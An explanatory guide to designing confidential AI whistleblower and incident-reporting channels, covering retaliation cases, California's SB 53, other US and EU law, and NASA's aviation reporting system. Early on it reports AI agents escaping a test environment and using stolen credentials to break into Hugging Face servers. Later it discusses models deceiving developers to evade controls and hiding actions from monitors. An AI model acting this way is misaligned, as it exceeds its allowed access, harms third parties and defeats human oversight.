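# How to design confidential AI incident reporting that protects the people who report

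## What gets reported, and how reporters come to harm

Confidential incident reporting lets people who witness a failure describe it to someone who can act on it, without their names reaching anyone who might punish them. The best-known scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. People who work on advanced AI have had more improvised options, each of which exposes them to different people: company hotlines, a few non-profit organisations, journalists, and posts on social media.

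### Incidents, near misses and insider reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or its developer's handling of it, caused harm or broke a safety rule. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

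A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an engineer notices that a test environment has an open route to the internet, and closes it before any model uses it. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and they won't hear of it unless the engineer or the company tells them. The same event would also be an incident if the company's safety policy promised a sealed environment, because the open route broke that policy.

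An insider is an employee, contractor or other person who learns of a matter through work with the developer. An insider report is that person's account of the matter to someone who might act on it. For example, Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says he complained repeatedly that its neglect of safety in the chatbot Grok "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. He made the allegation in a lawsuit filed in June 2026, which Claims Journal covered in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

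A company's report about itself differs from an individual's because managers and lawyers can review it before release, and nobody's job depends on hiding who wrote it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that duties to report usually fall on businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. California's SB 53 now places such a duty on large AI developers. But a company can only report what it has noticed. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits allege in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days after it happened. A company also chooses what to publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety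 incidents, and a duty to tell a regulator does not by itself change that.

### Four kinds of reporting

Insider reports differ in who knows the reporter's name, who can read the report, and when.

| Kind of report | Who knows the name | Who can read the report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone | Everyone | At once |
| Confidential | The recipient, who undertakes not to tell | The recipient, and anyone to whom the recipient passes a version without the name | On receipt |
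| Anonymous | Nobody but the reporter, if the precautions hold | The recipient | On receipt |
| Escrowed | Depending on the design, the intermediary or nobody, until release | Depending on the design, the intermediary or nobody; after release, the final recipient | When conditions set in advance are met |

Jacob Coxon reported his concerns openly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Few confidential reports will ever get that much attention, but he gave up his job to speak publicly.

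Confidential and anonymous reporting are easy to confuse, and companies' own descriptions do not always make the difference clear. A confidential report is only as safe as its recipient's discretion and record-keeping. Anonymity depends on how the report is sent. If someone calls a company's anonymous hotline from a company phone, the company can check who called.

In an escrow system, an intermediary holds a report and passes it on only if an agreed condition is met, such as a second person reporting the same matter. Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, works roughly this way. It stores encrypted accounts from uneasy technology workers and connects those with similar complaints, who can then go to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress as a group. This reduces the first-mover disadvantage, the extra risk to whoever reports first and alone. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers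 to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) found that Psst's employees were still doing the matching themselves while the organisation developed an algorithm to take over. Someone at Psst therefore had to be able to read at least enough of each account to compare it with the others. Anyone building an escrow system has to decide whether reports will be anonymous even to the intermediary or only confidential.

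### The exit agreements and the letter of 2024

Much of the present concern about AI insiders dates from a few weeks in 2024. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper said this was probably worth millions of dollars, in a passage that Futurism reproduced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. His reply appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.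 On 23 May, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and told them it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

If Altman was right, nobody ever lost a share under the clause. It could still deter people, because someone deciding whether to speak will think about what the company could take, and has no way of knowing how often it has done so. A ban on mentioning the agreement makes this worse, because signatories cannot tell each other whether they lost shares.

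On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. In it Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law did not fill the gap, they wrote, because it protects reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

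- to drop agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested benefits;
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, with trade secrets protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

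Alongside the last commitment, the signatories conceded that concerns should go through an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at an AI company, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names. Two of the eight who had left withheld theirs. With so few people this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if people fear losing a job more than being sued after they leave.

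OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That met only part of the letter's request, which was for a route to people outside the company and for anonymity that the reporter could verify.

Since then, OpenAI has disowned the equity clause, California has passed SB 53, and outside organisations such as Psst and AIWI have appeared. AIWI lets employees of leading AI developers anonymously ask independent experts a question, without disclosing confidential information, before deciding whether they have anything to report. The legal gap the signatories described also appears in official advice. Bommasani and colleagues observed that releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety policy may not break any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports. But the most prominent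 dispute of 2026 concerned people who were still employed rather than an exit agreement.

### How reporters come to harm

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to audit it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

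The three gave differing accounts of the reasons, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT never completed her request to remove it. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies. According to ABC News, it also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further detail.

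Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, but the dispute shows the form that a dismissal is likely to take. An employer that fires someone for reporting will usually cite a breach of its information rules instead. Almost any reporter will have given it something to cite, because a report on an AI incident contains the company's information. Even the suspicion of leaking can do harm. The three also felt they had to deny leaking information about OpenAI's latest model to a news site.

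Kim says a co-founder of xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he wrote a memo about security, though Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

Harm short of dismissal is harder to prove. A manager can pass someone over for promotion, move them off an interesting project or give them a lukewarm reference, and have an innocent explanation for each. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a reputation for disloyalty could shut a specialist out of most of the field. This does not always end a career. Kim, for example, became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

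Companies can take legal action against people even after they leave. Jones reported that Meta took a former executive to court over her memoir and dismissed about 20 staff for passing internal material to the press. A court case can hurt someone who is paying for a lawyer out of savings, even if the company loses. Colleagues may also stop talking freely to someone they think is a source, or resent them for the trouble. Jones also cites Dutch research in which most whistleblowers suffered severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems.

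Exposure by a leak is a harm of its own, because it makes all the others possible and nobody can reverse it. Even if a court orders back pay, the manager will still know who made the report.

### Who might seek the name

Five kinds of people have reason to look for the reporter, and each starts with some knowledge. Later choices about a channel need to be tested against all five.

The manager knows who worked on what, who was in the room and who objected. If Kim had followed his complaints with an anonymous report on the same subject, his supervisor could have identified him with little or no investigation.

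The employer has records of email, chat and building access, and logs of who opened which file. It also decides who gets to know what. Technology companies increasingly divide information among their staff, as Jones notes, which makes it harder for one person to see a whole problem. Dividing information also shortens the list of suspects when a particular fact leaks.

A litigant starts with little more than public documents but may be able to compel the recipient of a report to hand over its files. The litigant might be the employer, suing over a confidentiality agreement, or a party sympathetic to the reporter. For example, the non-profits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 would presumably welcome an insider's testimony, but a subpoena from a sympathetic plaintiff exposes the reporter as much as one from a hostile litigant.

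A hacker may start out knowing nothing about the company, but a successful break-in can reveal everything the reporting channel has stored, including names, drafts and message times. After the Hugging Face break-in, anyone building a reporting channel should count AI agents among the possible intruders.

Colleagues who could identify a reporter are easy to overlook. They don't have access to logs or the power to subpoena records, but they recognise turns of phrase, remember who was upset after a meeting, and talk to other people. In a scheme that introduces people with similar complaints to one another, a reporter may also be matched with a colleague.

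### Why a useful report identifies its author

To act on a report, the recipient needs detail, evidence, and preferably a person to question. Each of these narrows down who could have written the report.

The more specific a report is, the fewer people could have written it. At a hypothetical developer with 3,000 staff, a report that "a model escaped from a test" could come from anyone, but the company can easily deny it. Naming the test might narrow the possible reporters to the 60 people who worked on it, and quoting the log might narrow them to the 12 of those who could open it. If the report also describes the meeting at which a manager decided to tell nobody, and three of the 12 attended, only those three could have written it, and one of them is the manager. Encrypting the message doesn't help, because the identifying details are in the text. Reports of near misses tend to be easier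 to trace than reports of incidents, because fewer people know about them.

The 2024 letter shows how vagueness makes a complaint hard to assess. In the press coverage that accompanied it, Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and readers could not tell who was right. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges may have lacked detail because the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more.

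Removing trade secrets does not solve the problem either. William Saunders, another signatory, defined trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information that would help someone copy a system and deprive the company of its advantage. He defined confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions. A report can omit every trade secret and still consist entirely of confidential information. The omission protects the company's products but leaves in the account of the meeting, which points to the author. According to the three researchers, Balesni still lost his job after carefully removing sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

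AIWI's question service takes a cautious approach to this trade-off. The employee discloses nothing confidential, so the experts can say whether a worry sounds reasonable but have no evidence to investigate. Its encrypted messaging tool makes one thing easier, which is exchanging messages with someone whose name the service doesn't know. The employee's replies still need care, because a detail such as who chaired the meeting narrows the list of possible reporters as much in a reply as in the original report.

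## What the law protects and what it leaves open

When a company works out who reported it, the reporter's remaining defence is the law against retaliation. Anyone running a reporting channel needs to know what that law covers, because people will decide whether to report partly based on what the channel's operators tell them about it. California is the place to start because most leading American AI developers have their headquarters there and the state already has an AI whistleblower law.

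### Who can report what in California

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, puts duties on developers of the most powerful AI models and protects some of the employees who report them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

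The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four such incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
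- a developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or dies;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading, which includes anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one, which includes only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them. Until then, the people who run a reporting channel cannot tell a security engineer for certain that she is covered.

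A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the duties that SB 53 puts on developers. All other employees rely on the older section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. SB 53 leaves that section in place, so these employees can also report suspected breaches of the new duties.

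This closes part of the gap that the signatories of the 2024 letter described. A large frontier developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so breaking its own safety policy can be a violation of law. An engineer who finds an open route from a test environment to the internet can report a violation if the framework promises a sealed environment, even if nobody was harmed and her job has nothing to do with safety. Otherwise, she will probably have to be a covered employee and show a catastrophic risk. The company writes the framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it has some control over what its staff can safely report.

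The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model that threatened hundreds of lives in separate incidents might not qualify. A cyberattack directed by a human would not qualify, whatever its size.

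OpenAI's agents evaded control before they broke into Hugging Face, but an employee who foresaw the danger would have needed reasonable cause to expect damage on that scale. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the same case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected a warning to the government. They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns about a consumer product would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk, so someone in her position would usually have to point to a broken law.

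Neither provision covers contractors, although developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Institute for Law & AI thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Staff of outside evaluators such as METR cannot make that argument against the developer. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that legislators cut protection for evaluators from the bill at the last minute, and that developers can use non-disclosure agreements to keep them quiet. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

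### Where a protected report can go

The law protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the state Attorney General (including through the whistleblower hotline), a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. An employee who reports a violation of law under section 1102.5 can go to any government or law enforcement agency. So an employee is protected when reporting a violation to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, but not when warning it about a danger that breaks no law.

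Neither list includes journalists, the public, outside evaluators or safety organisations, even when the danger is imminent. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, which SB 53 does not name as a recipient.

Safety staff face a further difficulty because raising concerns is part of their job. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer may argue that a safety employee who reported a problem was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. Lawyers call reports made as part of a job duty speech, and states do not consistently protect it.

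### The company's own anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to run "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to write to someone whose name it doesn't know. A one-way drop box doesn't allow this. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

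If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The company therefore need not show the report to the accused, but the subdivision does not forbid the company from doing so. The exception also does not cover accused managers below that rank. An internal channel's rules should forbid showing a report to anyone it accuses.

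The requirement may also apply to few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information, though that count is now almost a year old. The statute does not define "reasonable" either. A company could have its in-house lawyers run the channel, and they owe their duty to the company, not the reporter. SB 53 also does not expressly bar a company from trying to find out who made a report. If only covered employees can use the channel, the company has few people to suspect.

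The most dangerous gap is between what an employee needs to make a report and what she needs to be protected for making it. She can use the channel in good faith, which means she honestly believes the information points to a danger or a violation. But she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to the same belief. Suppose she sees two odd lines in a log, honestly concludes that a model is hiding its actions from the company's monitors, and reports it. If the company identifies and dismisses her, and a court decides that two lines did not give her reasonable cause, she has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation. Early, uncertain reports are therefore the least protected, though they are often the most useful to a safety team. A company that invites staff to report anything in good faith should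 tell them that protection depends on a stricter test.

### What the state receives and what it does with it

A frontier developer must itself report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

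These deadlines matter to insiders because missing one violates the law. Once the 15 days have passed, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has filed nothing can report that failure, and in practice the incident with it. The employee may not be able to check, because incident reports are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed. The deadlines seldom apply to near misses, because every kind of critical safety incident except deception by a model requires that harm has already happened.

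The same exemption applies to reports from covered employees, so journalists and employers cannot obtain them through public-records requests. The exemption does not mention subpoenas, which have exposed people who reported incidents under other schemes. The Attorney General may also pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include risks to the employee who made the report.

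Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, which governs the hotline, requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore slightly too harsh on the hotline when it criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality requirement.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise the employees' confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents, though that requirement does not explicitly mention employees. Because there are so few developers, even the total number of reports could help identify someone who reported. If there is only one report in the first year, a company that has just had a dispute with a safety researcher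 may infer that the researcher made it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report more likely than not contributed to, say, her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and can award her lawyers' fees if she wins. These lawsuits will have to provide most of the deterrence, because the fines are small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's duties on transparency and incident reporting. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue.

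### Whether a deposit in escrow counts

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. It does not mention private escrows, so on a plain reading, an employee who leaves an encrypted account with a non-profit such as Psst has not made a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 leads to the same answer, because a non-profit is not a government agency.

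An employee who deposits a report with an escrow could still argue that the law protects her. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and a deposit may be the first step towards a report to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation by an employer who believes that an employee "may disclose" information to a listed recipient. This argument is stronger if she has told the escrow to send her report to the Attorney General as soon as a second one arrives. It is much weaker if the escrow plans to introduce her to other complainants, who may then choose to go to a journalist. The "may disclose" protection also covers only suspected violations of law, because SB 53's own ban on retaliation has no equivalent wording. It would be unwise to promise depositors protection based on these arguments.

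An employee's legal position improves once the escrow delivers her report to a recipient listed in SB 53. Nothing in the law requires her to deliver it in person, so a report sent on her instructions should count as hers. But the company can argue that it dismissed her for copying internal files to a private organisation months earlier, and would have done so even if she had never reported. If a court accepts this as a legitimate, independent reason, she loses. She remains exposed for as long as the escrow waits for a matching report. An escrow can reduce this risk by holding only her own account of events, with no company documents, and by letting her send it to the Attorney General at any time without waiting for a match.

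### When the holder is the reporter's lawyer

Leaving the report with a lawyer helps with trade secrets and subpoenas, but it does not make the report a protected disclosure, because the reporter's lawyer is not on the list of recipients either.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not name non-profits. The immunity does not stop a company from firing the person who reports, and it does not cover dangers that break no law. Saunders' distinction between trade secrets and confidential information suggests that it also does not cover much of what an insider knows. The company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

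Attorney-client privilege helps protect against subpoenas because a court generally cannot make a lawyer or client reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. A non-profit that is not acting as the reporter's lawyer lacks this protection, and a valid subpoena may require it to hand over any information it can read.

The privilege has limits that matter a good deal for an escrow:

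- It protects the conversation, not the facts or documents behind it. An existing company log does not become privileged because an employee gives it to her lawyer.
- It does not usually cover the client's identity, which is what an anonymous reporter most wants to hide.
- The lawyer must be giving legal advice. One who merely stores reports until they match is acting more like a warehouse, and a court may treat the reports accordingly.
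- The client can lose it by sharing. If she lets her lawyer send her account to a regulator or a journalist, that account will normally stop being privileged.

A lawyer who compares two clients' reports to see if they match is using each client's confidences to benefit the other, and needs consent from both. If one client wants to go to the press and the other wants a quiet settlement, the lawyer may have to drop one or both. Courts sometimes extend privilege to separate clients with a common legal interest, but the rules vary, and having the same complaint may not be enough. Each reporter is probably safer with her own lawyer, who advises her and holds the full account, while the escrow receives only what it needs for matching. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who handle AI cases, some of them for free.

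An employee cannot rely on the company's lawyers to keep her report confidential. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Debevoise, suggests that hiring outside counsel may strengthen privilege claims over an internal investigation. But that privilege belongs to the company, which can use it to keep her report from others or waive it and reveal what she said.

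### New York and the rest of the United States

New York's RAISE Act requires AI incident reporting but contains no whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make the rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but legislators removed the original bill's whistleblower protections in an earlier round of amendments.

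This matters less than it might, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring a legal violation or 50 victims. But before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless an exception such as imminent danger applies. Someone who reports only to an outside body, to stay hidden from the company, may therefore lose protection.

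Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and federal protection depends on the subject. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it, although Debevoise finds that the agency now gives less priority to enforcing this rule. A separate statute already protects employees of federal contractors who report some dangers to public health or safety, which may help staff at developers that sell to the government. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to widen these protections, and Newsroom America reported that the bill was on the House's floor list for 30 November.

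The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill many of the remaining gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Recipients would include regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers with authority to act. A successful claimant would get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

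The list also omits private escrows. The bill does protect "any lawful act" done "in providing information" to a listed recipient, which might include depositing a report in an escrow that later forwards it to one. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but object that an employer could defend itself by calling any response appropriate, however cosmetic. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, violations of state AI laws, lost equity and threats to an employee's visa. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic.

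The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it and has made little progress since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. But the Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor. POGO (2026), a government watchdog, reported in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the text its committee had produced. The amendment would then have to be added some other way. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

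Another federal bill could weaken whistleblower protection in California. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the Great American AI Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill includes some whistleblower protections, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) explained that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California and New York. Laws of general application, presumably including section 1102.5, would survive, but the SB 53 developer duties whose violation employees can now report probably would not.

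### The European Union

The EU has an official reporting channel for AI insiders and, since August 2026, has offered them protection from retaliation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, tell the reporter within 14 whether the case is within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six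 in exceptional cases.

For the first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard because the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, did not automatically cover breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. To be protected under the Directive, people who report must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance where official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It does not count a private escrow as an official channel.

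The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August, and listed the whistleblower tool among its means of enforcement. The Commission had proposed in late 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, and people cannot report breaches of those rules until they apply. The proposed delay makes little difference to people at developers of the most advanced models.

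Protection is weaker at the national level. The Directive works through each member state's statute, so an employee who loses a job in Dublin relies on Irish law. If a country's statute copied the Directive's original list of EU laws, its parliament may need to add the AI Act before the courts will apply the protection. Those who run a reporting channel should check this for each country.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if they cannot find an expert recipient in the United States. The office's reporting tool may well accept such a report. But the AI Office is neither the California Attorney General nor a US federal authority, and an EU member state's law probably would not help an employee fired in San Francisco.

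### What a channel may promise

The table gives the most that a channel could truthfully tell a reporter in December 2026.

| The reporter's question | California | Elsewhere in the US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect me if I report a violation? | Yes, if you are an employee with reasonable cause and go to a government agency or someone with authority in the company | Often, but it depends on the state and on the law broken | Yes for AI Act breaches, if you have reasonable grounds and national law is up to date |
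| What if the danger is lawful? | Only if you are a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Yes in New York; sometimes for staff of federal contractors; otherwise seldom | Usually not, though the AI Act's duties on systemic risk make more dangers reportable |
| What if I am a contractor? | Probably not protected | Protected in New York; varies elsewhere | Protected |
| Is a deposit with a private escrow protected? | Not before it reaches a listed recipient, and the earlier deposit may still be held against you | No general protection | Not by itself |
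| Does it help if my own lawyer holds it? | Yes, against subpoenas and some trade secret claims, but not against dismissal | The same | Depends on national law |
| Will officials keep my name secret? | The hotline must during its initial review; public-records requests cannot reach a covered employee's report | Depends on the agency | The AI Office undertakes to, and you need not give your name |
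| Can I go to the press? | Not with protection under SB 53 | Not as a rule | Sometimes, if official channels fail or the danger is imminent |
| When will I hear back? | Monthly from a large developer's internal channel; SB 53 sets the Attorney General no deadline | No general deadline | Within seven working days, then normally within three months |

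## Choosing who receives and holds the reports

SB 53 names the recipients to whom an employee can safely report, but she also has to trust one enough to report to it. The best evidence on this comes from American aviation. In 1975, its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited people to report safety problems to it and received nothing for six months. NASA took over the following year and received 1,464 reports in its first three months.

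### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They reported it through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that no system existed to pass such a warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018, said in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

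The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly, but they did not trust it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated the data or left some out. According to Connell, the pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if someone else received the reports.

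The FAA turned to NASA, a research agency that could not fine anyone or suspend a licence and wanted the data for its own work on human error. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA made changes such as keeping airline names out of the database. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, and Charles Billings, one of its founders at NASA, recorded 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

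The FAA changed the recipient and won the organisations' support at about the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. But it had offered to waive penalties under both schemes, so the waiver alone cannot explain the difference.

### What NASA does with a report

Anyone can file an ASRS report, online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. They leave the reporter's name on both. Reynard, then the system's director, adds in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the staff then tell the reporter what they have done and why.

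With other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. In 1979, analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those, according to Eisenbraun. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the people involved, for example by replacing airport names with "ZZZ". ASRS stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and eventually destroys the original report.

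A report to ASRS is therefore confidential at first and then becomes practically anonymous. Someone with a court order would find no name in the files unless the order arrived before ASRS returned the strip. The drawback is that the analysts can no longer ask the reporter anything. Reynard explains that their mandate also forbids them to check a report with anyone else.

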